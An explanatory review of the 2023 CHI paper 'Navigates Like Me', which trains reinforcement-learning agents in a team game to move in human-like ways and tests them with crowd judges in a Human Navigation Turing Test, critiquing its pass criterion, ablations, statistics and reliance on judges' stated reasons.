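# "Navigates Like Me": how people judge whether a video game agent moves like a human

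## What problem did the study address, and how was its agent built?

*Navigates Like Me*, by Stephanie Milani, Arthur Juliani and colleagues, studies how people judge whether a video game character moves like a human. It appeared in April 2023 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Its ten authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft Research, the British game studio Ninja Theory and the company Monumo. They wanted to build an agent (a program that steers a game character) whose way of crossing a map people could not tell from a person's. They also wanted to learn which features of the movement people use to decide.

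The study measured human-likeness, or how closely behaviour resembles what a person would do, with the Human Navigation Turing Test (HNTT). A judge watches two short videos side by side, one of a person and one of an agent covering the same kind of route, and picks the more human-like. The test is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which a judge questions two hidden respondents and tries to work out which is the machine. HNTT judges watch recordings instead of asking questions.

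### Why developers and researchers want human-like movement

Most games contain non-player characters, which no human player controls. Developers want them to be believable because odd behaviour breaks the player's absorption in the game, and earlier research found that people enjoy playing against human-like opponents more. Studios have traditionally scripted these characters by hand, which takes a lot of time. Agents that learn for themselves could save much of that work, but they can play well without behaving believably. Milani and colleagues point to agents that beat world champions at modern games but behaved so unusually that mixed teams of people and agents worked together far less well.

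Human-like behavior also has practical value outside games. Human drivers have to interpret and anticipate what a driverless car will do, and they can do that only if the car behaves somewhat as a person would.

The researchers chose to study walking and running from one point to another because nearly every game in which a character moves through a world requires it. Earlier Turing-style tests often covered the whole range of behaviour in a game, which made it hard to draw practical advice for designers from the results. The researchers wanted characters to be convincing, but did not want players to believe that a person was controlling them when none was.

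### The game and the task

The study used *Bleeding Edge*, a Ninja Theory game that the paper does not name. Researchers on Microsoft's *Project Paidia* also used the game to train agents that cooperate with human players. Two teams of four fight each other online, choosing from 13 characters with different abilities. Players spend much of a match running to capture a position, pick up an item or carry it to a platform. The researchers kept this running for the study but removed the fighting.

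The 2023 study used the task from *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) unchanged. The character starts on an island outside the main map and has to cross to the map at one of three jump areas, then reach a goal marked by three blue containers. The game places the goal at random in one of 16 equally likely positions. The main map measures roughly 500 by 320 metres and has many obstacles and changes of height. In preliminary tests, human players took 26 seconds on average to reach a goal.

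### The 2021 test

Devlin and colleagues also ran the first HNTT. They recruited 60 judges through internal Microsoft mailing lists and divided them between two studies of 30. Each judge saw six pairs of videos showing a person and an agent, and four pairs showing two agents, and answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?" One study used what the researchers called the hybrid agent, and the other used the symbolic agent.

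Judges could usually tell the real person from either agent. They picked the person with a mean accuracy of 0.84 against the hybrid agent and 0.77 against the symbolic agent, where guessing would give 0.5. This order is a little surprising, because the researchers had expected the hybrid agent to move more like a person, since it receives a coarse picture of its surroundings. But the gap is only weak evidence that the symbolic agent moves more like a person, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and compares two separate groups of judges who watched different clips.

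A year later, Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) reported that judges could not reliably distinguish one of their agents from a person. They published the result as an extended abstract, a short form of conference paper, titled *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*. On the project's code page, *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, the researchers call this agent the first to pass the test. Eight of the 2023 paper's ten authors had worked on the abstract. The 2023 paper describes the design of an agent that passed and defines passing more strictly than the 2021 study did.

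### How the baseline agents learned

All of these agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, selects one action from a fixed list, and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that turns situations into actions is the policy, in this case a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that the rewards over a whole run add up to as much as possible. In symbols, it seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

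$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The 2023 study set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 60 steps away counts for about 55% of its face value.

That sum depends only on whether and how soon the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that whips its camera about and scrapes along walls scores as well as a graceful one that takes the same time. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds terms to the reward, either to guide the agent before it reaches the goal or to penalize unwanted habits. Milani and colleagues favoured it partly because it suits people with no background in machine learning. A game designer can set the penalty for hitting a wall without touching the learning algorithm's settings, and can later swap the algorithm for another.

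The 2023 study retrained the two agents from 2021 as baselines. The symbolic agent receives only the distance and angle to the goal, its own position, and the average distance to the visible surfaces. The hybrid agent receives the same numbers plus a 32-by-32-pixel depth image, in which each pixel records a distance rather than a colour.

Both baselines have eight actions. They can do nothing, move forward, or turn left or right by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. Their reward has four parts:

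- +1 for reaching the goal
- a small reward for each bit of progress towards it
- −1 for dying, since the character can fall off the edge of the map
- −0.01 for every step taken

Every one of these terms serves to get the character to the goal alive and fast.

### Three faults and their fixes

To design a better agent, the researchers looked at examples of how the baselines moved and picked out three kinds of behaviour that seemed wrong. They added a penalty for each to create the reward-shaping agent, which has the same inputs and network as the hybrid agent.

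| Fault in the baselines | Penalty in the reward-shaping agent |
|---|---|
| Swinging the camera wildly or turning suddenly | A penalty for swift changes of camera angle above a threshold of 0.15 |
| Frequently running into walls | −0.05 for a collision |
| Sometimes moving more slowly than expected | −0.01 for a step that covers less than 220 map units |

The authors chose the values to fit the existing rewards and experts' opinions of how much each fault mattered. They give the threshold for the camera penalty without a unit and don't state the size of the penalty, so anyone rebuilding the agent from the paper would have to guess at both.

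They also gave the agent finer control by enlarging its set of actions from 8 to 14. It can still do nothing or move forward, but it can now turn 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 or 90 degrees to either side. If the goal lies 20 degrees to the left of the character's heading, a baseline agent, whose smallest turn is 30 degrees, must either overshoot by 10 degrees and correct later or continue slightly off course. Over a whole run, repeated overshoots and corrections would look like zigzagging. The reward-shaping agent can turn 18 degrees, which leaves it only 2 degrees off course.

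The penalty is 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for a collision, so a collision is penalized as much as five steps, or about one second of play. Milani and colleagues write that a step lasts around 5 seconds, but this must be a slip, because they also report that a trained agent needs about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, to reach the goal, and that an untrained one needs about 140 steps, or 28 seconds. Both pairs of figures give five steps per second. The 2021 study had a similar rate, with a limit of 210 steps in about 50 seconds.

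The 0.05 collision penalty is mild, so it encourages the agent to avoid a wall only when the detour is short. Leaving aside the discount and the progress reward, a detour of three extra steps adds 0.03 in step penalties, so it is worth taking to avoid a collision. A detour of six extra steps adds 0.06, so an agent that maximises its reward should hit the wall instead. Standing still for a second gives the reward-shaping agent 0.10 in penalties, compared with 0.05 in step penalties for a baseline agent. If a collision also stops the character, the penalties for that step total 0.07.

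Weights like these can lower an agent's score if they are too heavy. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, penalised shaking and spinning in several 3D games. In one, a banana-collecting game, an agent with a constant penalty weight scored clearly worse than all the others. Their own method keeps the weight near zero until the agent is playing reasonably well, then raises it, which preserved most of the score while sharply reducing the shaking and spinning. Fixed penalties are still used. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a robot trained with a −0.01 step cost and a small penalty for abrupt changes in turning speed. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, accept that such penalties work but object to the effort of designing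 them by hand. Their agents select from short sequences of actions distilled from recordings of people. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) have since refined this approach in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*.

### Equal skill, but no ablation

The fixed penalties in the 2023 study did not make the agent worse at its task. The researchers trained all three agents with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which improves a policy through many small updates and limits how much each update can change it. Each agent trained for 15 hours, or 10 million steps, and the researchers repeated the training from at least three random starting points. By the end, all three agents reached the goal in about 60 steps on average. This similarity mattered for the test that followed, because if the reward-shaping agent had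 been better at finding its way, judges might have taken it for a person for that reason. The study would then have measured navigation skill rather than how humanlike the movement looked.

This agent shares its inputs, network and training algorithm with the hybrid agent, so a difference in how judges see them most likely comes from the new penalties and new actions together. The effects of these two changes can't be separated, because the researchers made both at once and ran no ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time to see what each contributes.

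Either change could account for most of the smoother movement. Finer turns might be enough without a penalty, or the camera penalty might have worked with the old eight actions by making large turns rare. It is also possible that neither does much alone, since a penalty on abrupt turns gives the agent a reason to prefer gentle ones, and the baselines had no turn gentler than 30 degrees. The difference matters to a studio because adding six turning angles is easy, whereas penalties have to be weighed against each other and probably set afresh for every game. Testing two more agents, one with the new penalties and the old actions and the other with the new actions and the old reward, would have helped considerably to separate the effects.

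## Could judges tell the agents from a person?

Judges could usually tell the symbolic and hybrid agents from a person. Against the reward-shaping agent, the typical judge correctly identified the person in three of six trials, the result expected from guessing. Milani and colleagues concluded that this agent passed the HNTT and that the other two failed.

### How the researchers ran the test

The researchers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran three studies, each comparing one agent with human players. Fifty judges saw the hybrid agent, 50 saw the symbolic agent and 92 saw the reward-shaping agent. The first two studies repeated the 2021 comparisons to check that crowd workers would judge similarly to Microsoft's staff.

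Workers had to be adults in the United States who spoke English and had completed more than 500 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. The survey took about half an hour and paid $6.50, plus a $1 bonus for careful answers. The researchers read the written answers and excluded those that were full of typos, copied from elsewhere or nonsensical. They don't report how many they excluded.

Each judge completed six trials, and all the judges in a study saw the same six pairs of videos. The order of the trials was random, and so was the order of the two videos within each trial. For every pair, judges answered three questions:

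- which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world"
- why they thought so, in their own words
- how certain they were, on a five-point scale

Judges never found out which videos showed the agent, so they could not learn from their mistakes along the way.

The researchers had the latest saved version of each agent cross the map 100 times and drew the agent clips at random from those runs. The human clips came from 40 recordings that Devlin and colleagues had published. Both characters in a pair were heading for the same goal, so the three studies had to use different human clips. The researchers also cut the last few seconds of each human video. The players had stopped their recordings by hand and so stood still for a moment at the end, which would have shown judges that they were human.

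### The pass mark and the results

Devlin and colleagues compared judges' accuracy with chance but set no formal pass mark. Milani and colleagues set one using the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result might vary with a different sample of people. For the reward-shaping agent, they drew 92 scores at random from the 92 judges' accuracy scores, allowing the same score to be drawn more than once, and recorded the median, the middle score when all are in order. They did this 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of those medians is the 95% confidence interval, and the agent passes if the interval includes 0.5, the accuracy expected by chance.

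| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Middle half of judges | 95% interval for the median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 | Fails |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 | Fails |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Passes |

Because the studies differed in size, the researchers also recalculated the interval for 100 random samples of 50 judges from the reward-shaping group. Every interval included 0.5, and the average interval ran from 0.44 to 0.63. This check was easy to pass, since smaller samples give wider intervals and the full group's median was already 0.5.

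The difference between the agents is the firmest result here. Judges gave a median of five right answers out of six (0.83) for both the symbolic and hybrid agents, against three for the reward-shaping agent, and the intervals do not overlap. The studies also used different human clips, and the symbolic agent's clips lasted 8.3 seconds on average while the hybrid agent's lasted 15.3. Clip length probably made little difference, since the median was the same for those two agents.

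### How much a pass proves

Showing that judges *cannot* tell the reward-shaping agent from a person is harder. An agent passes when the researchers find no difference, which can happen because the study is too small. Suppose two of only three judges get every trial right and the third gets three out of six. The bootstrap interval would run from 0.50 to 1.00, and the agent would pass. Under this rule, researchers who want an agent to pass have a reason to recruit fewer judges.

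The usual remedy is an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance what range around 0.5 counts as close enough, say 0.45 to 0.55, and the agent passes only if the whole 95% interval for the judges' mean accuracy lies inside it. Milani and colleagues set no such range, although they had enough judges to run the test. With 92 judges guessing on six trials each, the interval would extend only about 0.04 to either side of the mean.

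The published interval for the median, 0.50 to 0.50, appears narrow enough to pass any equivalence test, mainly because accuracy is measured in sixths. When many judges score exactly 3/6, the median stays at 3/6 in nearly every redraw, whatever the other judges scored.

The table shows how much this can matter by comparing invented scores for 92 judges with the scores expected if all 92 were guessing.

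| Trials right | Judges in the invented example | Judges expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 32 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 13 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 22 | 1.4 |

Both columns have a median of 0.50, with the middle half of judges between 0.33 and 0.67, exactly as in the published results. Both also give a bootstrap interval of 0.50 to 0.50. But the mean accuracy in the invented example is

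$$\frac{25\times 2+32\times 3+13\times 4+22\times 6}{92\times 6}=\frac{330}{552}\approx 0.60$$

and a 95% interval for that mean runs from about 0.55 to 0.65, which excludes chance. Nearly a quarter of these imaginary judges picked the person every single time. The agent would pass on the median and fail on the mean.

This is hypothetical because the paper gives no mean, and there are signs that the real one was lower than 0.60. The paper's regression of accuracy on gaming experience predicts about 0.50 for a judge who knows action games moderately well and has never heard of this one. But the average interval in the check with 50 judges reached further above 0.5 than below it, which may mean that slightly more judges scored above 0.5 than below. Milani and colleagues write that all their data are public, which should make it possible to calculate the mean. They direct readers to Devlin and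 colleagues' repository, but its front page lists the judgments from 2021 and names no file for those from 2023.

The result also rests on only six pairs of videos, a problem that more judges would not solve. Having 92 people watch the same six pairs can reveal a lot about those pairs, but much less about how the agent moves in general. All 40 human recordings came from just three players, who knew the map well. If one of them moved stiffly, judges might have mistaken that player for the agent, which would have made the agent seem more human by comparison.

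Judges can score 0.5 without guessing. If every judge picked the person in three of the pairs and the agent in the other three, each would score exactly 0.5 and the agent would pass. Yet the judges would agree completely, and they would be seeing a real difference between the videos but misinterpreting it half the time. Accuracy for each pair would show whether something like this happened, but the paper reports accuracy only by judge.

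Oddly, if judges consistently found an agent *more* human-like than the real person, it would also fail this criterion, given enough judges, because their median would fall below 0.5.

### Like a person walking, or like a person playing?

The 2021 question was "Which video is more likely to be human?" Milani and colleagues instead asked about movement "in the real world" because they wanted to make characters convincing without passing them off as human players.

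Judges interpreted the new question in two ways. One took it to be about a person physically making the movements, and objected that anyone who jumped down as far as the character in one video would be badly hurt. Another took it to be about a person playing with a controller, and thought a character that bumped into a wall and corrected its course showed that the player had looked away for a moment.

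To find out how common each reading was, two annotators read 53 of the written reasons. Eleven clearly concerned playing a video game and two clearly concerned moving about in the real world. The annotators could not tell which reading applied in the other 40. The researchers suspect that their questions about gaming experience, which judges answered before the trials, had made judges think of games. The trial page probably did too, since it included the instruction to "assume the human is a competent player and knows the map".

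Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues had already drawn much the same distinction in *Assessing Believability*. They call it character believability when someone believes that the character is a living being, and player believability when someone believes that a person is controlling it. The same behaviour can increase one and reduce the other. For example, players often strafe (move sideways while facing forward), and some judges in the 2023 study named this as something a human player would do, although people don't normally walk that way in real life.

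Whether an agent should behave like a human player or like a person in real life depends on what it is for. An agent that playtests an unfinished game to find its faults stands in for future players, so it should behave like someone at the controls, strafing included. So should an agent that takes over a player's character when the connection drops. A character meant to keep players immersed in the game's world should instead move as a person really would.

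This is a problem for the scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the chosen video shows the real player. That rule fits the 2021 question, but under the real-world reading the real player may not be the right answer, because an agent that runs steadily along a path may look more like a pedestrian than a gamer does. A judge who took the new question literally and chose the agent would be marked wrong, and the agent would come closer to passing. The ambiguity can't explain the whole result, though, because judges of the symbolic and hybrid agents answered the same question, and most of them picked the real player most of the time.

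For future studies, Milani and colleagues suggest asking both questions, so that judges can see the contrast, or describing the situation judges should imagine.

### Watching or taking part

HNTT judges could pause, rewind and replay the videos, but they could not block the character's path or move the camera. The researchers accept that allowing this might have led to different findings. They used recordings partly for practical reasons. A live test needs a judge and a human player at the same time, the pandemic ruled out in-person sessions, and the researchers could not send their private version of the game to people at home.

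They also had a reason of principle, which came from BotPrize, a contest for programs that play a shooting game like a human. According to *Botprize 2010* (Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, 2010), the 2008 and 2009 contests followed Turing's format, with one judge, one bot and one other person in each match. Hingston (2010), in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots*, then introduced a version in which several people and several bots played together, and every person was both a judge and a player. Each person carried a gun with two modes, one for shooting opponents they took for bots and one for shooting those they took for people.

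This turned judging into part of the game. Togelius and colleagues report that in the 2010 contest, some people concentrated on judging and others on playing. One man focused so much on judging that he was rated the least human of all the contestants, including the bots. Some judges complained that the event was neither a real game nor a proper experiment. Togelius and colleagues argue that an outside observer may judge more accurately because they can give the task their full attention.

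UT News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) reported that the two winning bots had a humanness rating of 52%, while human players averaged 40%. In GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test*, Risto Miikkulainen explained that one of the winners copied its opponents' actions because people like to see behaviour that mirrors their own. A bot can't mirror judges who only watch a recording, but those judges also lose the chance to probe it.

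But outside observers also make mistakes. At a games fair in 2010, Togelius and colleagues showed 60 people videos of *Super Mario Bros*, some played by bots and some by one person. Only 22 thought the human player was human, and 32 thought he was a computer. Seventeen thought the best bot was human. The HNTT avoids one cause of these mistakes, because a judge who suspects every player is a computer still has to choose one of the two videos.

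BotPrize has since adopted both methods. In its *Unity FPS · Human-Like AI Challenge* (2026), judges who played in the same match determined half of each contestant's score, and judges who watched anonymous videos determined the other half.

| Contestant | Judged in play | Judged on video |
|---|---|---|
| Player 4 (human) | 100% | 77% |
| Player1 (human) | 100% | 44% |
| PepeBot | 50% | 35% |
| ADANN (bot) | 7% | 21% |

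The gap between the lower-scoring human and the better bot was 50 percentage points in play and nine on video. Two people and two bots provide only weak evidence, but it suggests that people can be much harder to tell from bots on video than in a shared game. The reward-shaping agent has passed only on video, so it might not pass if the judge could get in its way.

Rautureau (2026) raises a more basic objection that would also apply to live tests. *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents Beyond Behavioural Alignment*, a master's thesis mostly about board games, argues that Turing-style tests define human play too narrowly. In these tests, an agent counts as human-like if its behaviour looks right, regardless of how it arrives at that behaviour. Chess players typically weigh three or four moves out of thirty or so, and people often play below their strength to keep an opponent happy. An agent could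 match these players' moves without sharing their limits or motives.

A studio that wants a character to look right as it runs past needs little more than surface resemblance. People who have to work with an agent need more, because an agent that resembles a person only on the surface may do something unexpected when the situation changes. Rautureau also points out that there is no single human way to play, an objection that applies directly to the HNTT. A human beginner might get lost and run in circles, but judges had just read that the human player was competent and knew the map, so they had good reason to pick the other video as the human one.

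## What cues did judges cite, and did the cues help them?

Judges cited smooth movement most often. Looking for the smoother character probably helped them judge the hybrid agent, which tended to turn abruptly. It helped much less with the reward-shaping agent, because the researchers had trained that agent to turn gently.

### How the annotators sorted the answers

Milani and colleagues analysed judges' written reasons from the hybrid and reward-shaping studies to compare an agent that failed the HNTT with one that passed. They drew three answers at random from each judge and discarded any that were ambiguous or fitted none of their categories. This left 395 of a possible 426 answers from 142 judges.

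Two annotators assigned short labels, called codes, to the reasons judges gave. They took their first list from the 2022 study by Zuniga and colleagues and revised it while practising on 53 answers. The published list has six codes.

| Code | What the judge comments on | Example from an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of movement | Whether the character or camera moves fluidly, or jerks and zigzags | "Movements are way more smooth" |
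| Goal-directedness | Whether the character seems to know where it is going | "Deliberate camera movements" |
| Collision avoidance | Whether it steers clear of obstacles | "Runs into a box" |
| Environment receptivity | Whether it responds to its surroundings, for example by keeping to a path or collecting useful items | "Ignores all the health/mana/etc" |
| Intuition | An impression the judge can't pin down | "Just a feeling" |
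| Self-reference | A likeness to the judge's own movement or play | "how I navigate with that view" |

For the first four codes, the annotators also recorded whether the judge described more or less of that quality. For every code, they noted whether the comment was about the video the judge had picked as human-like or the one the judge had rejected. For example, one judge wrote that the character in Video B ran in straight lines to where he needed to be, while the one in Video A ran in circles and into objects. The annotators coded Video B as smoother and more goal-directed, and Video A as less goal-directed and worse at avoiding collisions.

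When a comment fitted two codes, the annotators used the more specific one, since "it hits walls" is more useful to a designer than "it lacks purpose". For example, they coded comments about dodging a wall only as collision avoidance, although dodging a wall is also a way of heading for the goal. The share of each code therefore depends partly on this rule, and goal-directedness would have had a larger share without it.

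To check that both annotators understood the codes in the same way, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each used the code just as often but at random. Suppose each annotator gives a code to 20 answers out of 100, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

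The annotators' average kappa was 0.84 on the practice answers and 0.78 on the 99 main-set answers that both coded, though the ten values printed for the main set average 0.80. The main-set figure is the fairer test because the annotators had settled the codes by discussing the practice answers. Both averages are high, but the annotators agreed less about some kinds of criticism. Kappa for "less smooth" was only 0.64 in both sets, so small differences in how often judges called a character jerky don't mean much.

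The coding guide in the appendix also lists a seventh code, "non-mechanistic", for answers that treat flaws as human and perfection as a sign of a machine. Its keywords include "makes mistakes" and "too perfect". Milani and colleagues don't report any results for this code or explain why they dropped it. This is unfortunate because they attribute judges' mistakes to a belief that AI moves too perfectly, and this code would have recorded that belief most directly. Annotators were also supposed to code a comment about smoothness only as smoothness, even if the judge was describing a stereotype of a bot.

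### Why a familiar cue stops working

Judges most often cited smoothness, environment receptivity and goal-directedness. They mostly described the character they took for human as smoother, more aware of its surroundings and more purposeful, and the other as lacking these qualities. Smoothness made up about 40% of the codes for the character they picked and about 49% for the one they rejected. Intuition and self-reference came up about equally often for both characters.

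The researchers found no difference between the two studies in how often judges used each code, though they report no figures for this comparison. They conclude that people have fairly stable ideas about what human movement looks like, whichever agent they are watching.

If judges' ideas of how people move stay the same, designers can easily build agents to match them. For example, a judge who always picks the smoother character as the human would get five of six pairs right if the person were smoother in five. With a new agent that is smoother than the person in half the pairs, the same judge would get three right, and with one that is smoother in all six, none. The judge would be looking just as carefully each time, but smoothness would no longer reliably identify the person.

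Researchers have seen the same thing with other kinds of AI output. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI-generated art, describes a study in which Miller and colleagues found that the facial features people took as signs of a real face were the same ones that made AI faces look real. Luqman and colleagues had 22 people compare videos of people and trained agents. In the hardest task to judge, turning a pen in the hand, the evaluators often found no reliable cue, and the best agents fooled them nearly half the time.

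### Did accurate judges hold different beliefs?

Milani and colleagues also compared judges who scored above 80% with the rest. Each judge had six trials, so the accurate group got five or six right. The less accurate group included judges who got four right, which is better than chance.

Accurate and less accurate judges mentioned smoothness equally often. Accurate judges more often described the character they took for human as smooth, while less accurate judges more often gave smoothness as a reason for thinking a character was a machine. Less accurate judges also referred more to how the characters responded to their surroundings. One of them picked the wrong video because its character took the more obvious route, explaining that "A human generally would take the easiest route."

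"Navigates Like Me" suggests that fixed beliefs about AI may steer these judgments. Someone who thinks machines are clumsy would pick the smoother character as more human, while someone who thinks they navigate perfectly would pick the rougher one. The first belief happened to match the agents in the study better.

Beliefs of this kind seem to affect how people judge voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to recordings like those used in telephone scams and tried to tell human voices from synthetic ones. Some assumed that banks use automated callers, so they labelled certain scripts as AI regardless of how the voice sounded. One pointed out that a machine could add breathing and background noise to trick people, so those sounds wouldn't show that a caller was human.

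But the comparison in the 2023 study is weak evidence for this explanation, because the researchers appear to have pooled judges who saw different agents. The hybrid agent was much easier to spot, so the judges who saw it were far more likely to be in the accurate group. The published medians and quartiles give rough limits on how many were.

| Group | Saw the hybrid agent | Saw the reward-shaping agent |
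|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5 or 6 right) | At least 25 | At most about 23 |
| Less accurate (4 or fewer right) | At most 25 | At least about 69 |

About a third of the judges assessed the hybrid agent, but they made up at least half of the accurate group. If the judges of the reward-shaping agent were guessing, only about ten of them would have scored five or six, and the hybrid agent's judges would make up more than 70% of the accurate group.

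The two groups might therefore have written different things simply because they watched different videos. Judges who saw the hybrid agent could compare its jerky movement with a human player's fluid movement, and would naturally describe the human-like character as smooth. Those who saw the reward-shaping agent were often comparing two fairly smooth characters, so they would more often have been able to mention smoothness when describing the one they rejected.

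Pooling the two studies may be defensible, because if their judges used the codes in the same proportions, pooling could not by itself create a difference between accurate and less accurate judges. But "Navigates Like Me" does not give those proportions, so it is hard to know how similar they were. It also does not report a significance test for the difference between accurate and less accurate judges.

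Splitting the judges by accuracy within each study would be a better test, and it might even give opposite results. If the reward-shaping agent moved more smoothly than the people did, judges who regarded smoothness as a sign of a machine should have been more accurate in that study.

Even then, the written answers couldn't show that a belief had caused the mistakes. Suppose the person moves more smoothly than the agent, and a judge guesses at random and mistakes the person for the agent. If the judge then describes both videos honestly, they will write that the supposed agent moved smoothly. That answer will look like a belief that machines move perfectly, even though the judge held no such belief.

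### Do people know why they chose?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report the causes of their own judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people asked to explain a choice often work out a plausible cause and report that instead. In one experiment they describe, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and then moved towards the view they had argued for. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

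Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations would be right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. Smoothness is both, so a judge who cites it may well have relied on it. But a judge who chose on a hunch might also cite smoothness, because it sounds like a good reason. And a judge swayed by a slight pause before a jump might never mention it.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gives some grounds for this worry. In text-based Turing tests, human judges and AI models acting as judges gave strikingly similar reasons. An AI model can't look into a person's mind, so common ideas about how people talk may be enough to produce such reasons. Alternatively, both kinds of judge may actually have relied on the same features.

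More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices, which suggests that they weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

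These participants had an easier task than the HNTT judges. They had a list of attributes and were deciding what they liked, whereas the judges had to find their own cues in a few seconds of video and use them to answer a factual question. The results show that people can know how they made a choice, but they don't show that the HNTT judges knew how they made theirs.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection concerns only the process. This may answer the sceptics, but it doesn't help a game designer, who needs to know which features of the movement caused the judgment.

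*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know what they are paying attention to. The 395 answers are therefore better evidence of what judges noticed than of what decided their choice. Researchers could test whether smoothness decides the choice by showing one group of judges a run with its jerky camera movements and another group the same run without them, then comparing the groups' choices. The comparison between the hybrid and reward-shaping agents is a rough version of this experiment, but those agents also had different penalties for hitting walls and moving slowly.

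### Did gamers do better?

Experience with games did not predict accuracy in any of the three studies. Milani and colleagues asked judges how well they knew action games and this game, then used a regression to test whether either answer predicted their scores.

| Agent | Change in accuracy per step of general familiarity | Change per step of familiarity with this game | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
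|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid | +0.06 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Reward-shaping | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

None of these effects was statistically significant. "Navigates Like Me" suggests that nearly everyone has a good sense of how people walk and run, whether or not they play games. It predicts that experience will matter more in the full game, which includes fighting and tactics, because earlier research in other settings found that people who knew a subject well were better at judging human-likeness in it.

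The studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit. General familiarity has a positive coefficient in all three, and in the hybrid study a judge three steps higher on the familiarity scale would be expected to judge about one more trial in six correctly.

One of the printed statistics for the hybrid study is wrong. The authors give an F value, which tests whether the regression as a whole predicts anything, of 0.26. With 50 judges and two predictors, an $R^2$ of 0.06 implies

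$$F=\frac{0.06/2}{(1-0.06)/47}=1.5$$

The printed p-value is 0.261, so someone probably typed the p-value in place of F. An F of about 1.5 is still far from significant, so the conclusion stands.

### How sure were the judges?

The researchers scored how certain judges were, with lower numbers meaning greater certainty. The median score was 1.92 for the hybrid agent and 2.17 for both the symbolic and reward-shaping agents. If the scale runs from 1 for "extremely certain" to 5 for "extremely uncertain", the typical judge in every study was "somewhat certain".

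Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy across the studies. Judges of the reward-shaping agent typically scored three out of six and judges of the symbolic agent typically scored five, but the two groups were equally confident. Miller and colleagues found that the people who made the most mistakes when judging AI-generated faces were also the most confident.

Judges of the hybrid agent were usually right, so most of their confidence was justified. Judges of the reward-shaping agent were only slightly less confident but did no better than chance, so their confidence looks false. Yet Milani and colleagues conclude that judges showed less "false confidence" with the reward-shaping agent than with the hybrid agent, which is an odd way to describe these results.

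The difference in certainty may also come mostly from the length of the videos rather than from how the agents moved. The symbolic agent's videos averaged 8.3 seconds, about half as long as the hybrid agent's, and the authors suspect that judges felt less sure about the symbolic agent because they had less time to watch it. In pilot studies, the authors had found videos under 10 seconds too short for judging navigation. They don't give an average length for the reward-shaping agent's videos, so video length might explain its result too.

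The gap between the medians is only a quarter of a point, and "Navigates Like Me" reports no test of whether it could be due to chance. It also doesn't report whether individual judges were right more often on the trials where they felt sure, which would most directly show whether a judge's confidence predicted accuracy.

### Fitting agents to players

Because judges seemed to have different ideas of human movement, Milani and colleagues suggest that studios stop trying to build one agent that looks human to everyone. A studio could run a test like the HNTT to learn what players look for, then build several agents to match the most common expectations. Players would choose which characters to interact with, so someone who finds smooth movement human could pick a smoother one.

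"Navigates Like Me" also proposes that agents learn directly from players, who could watch two runs and choose the one they prefer, or record a run of their own. This would help with goals that are hard to express as a reward, such as building a house in the same style as the houses around it. Most people understand what that means, but it is very hard to write a formula that rewards it. The paper recommends involving a wide range of players, because ideas about human behaviour vary between individuals and cultures.

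Training agents on players' preferences seems safer than designing them around the reasons people give, because those reasons may not guide their judgments. An agent trained on players' choices can learn what players respond to even if they can't explain it. But it would still learn how players expect a person to move, which may differ from how people actually move.

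## Can an automated measure replace the judges?

Automated measures cannot yet replace the judges. They can separate people from agents that move in an obviously artificial way, but they have done badly at predicting which of two agents people will find more human-like. This may be partly because people's judgments don't fit on a single scale, so no single score could reproduce them.

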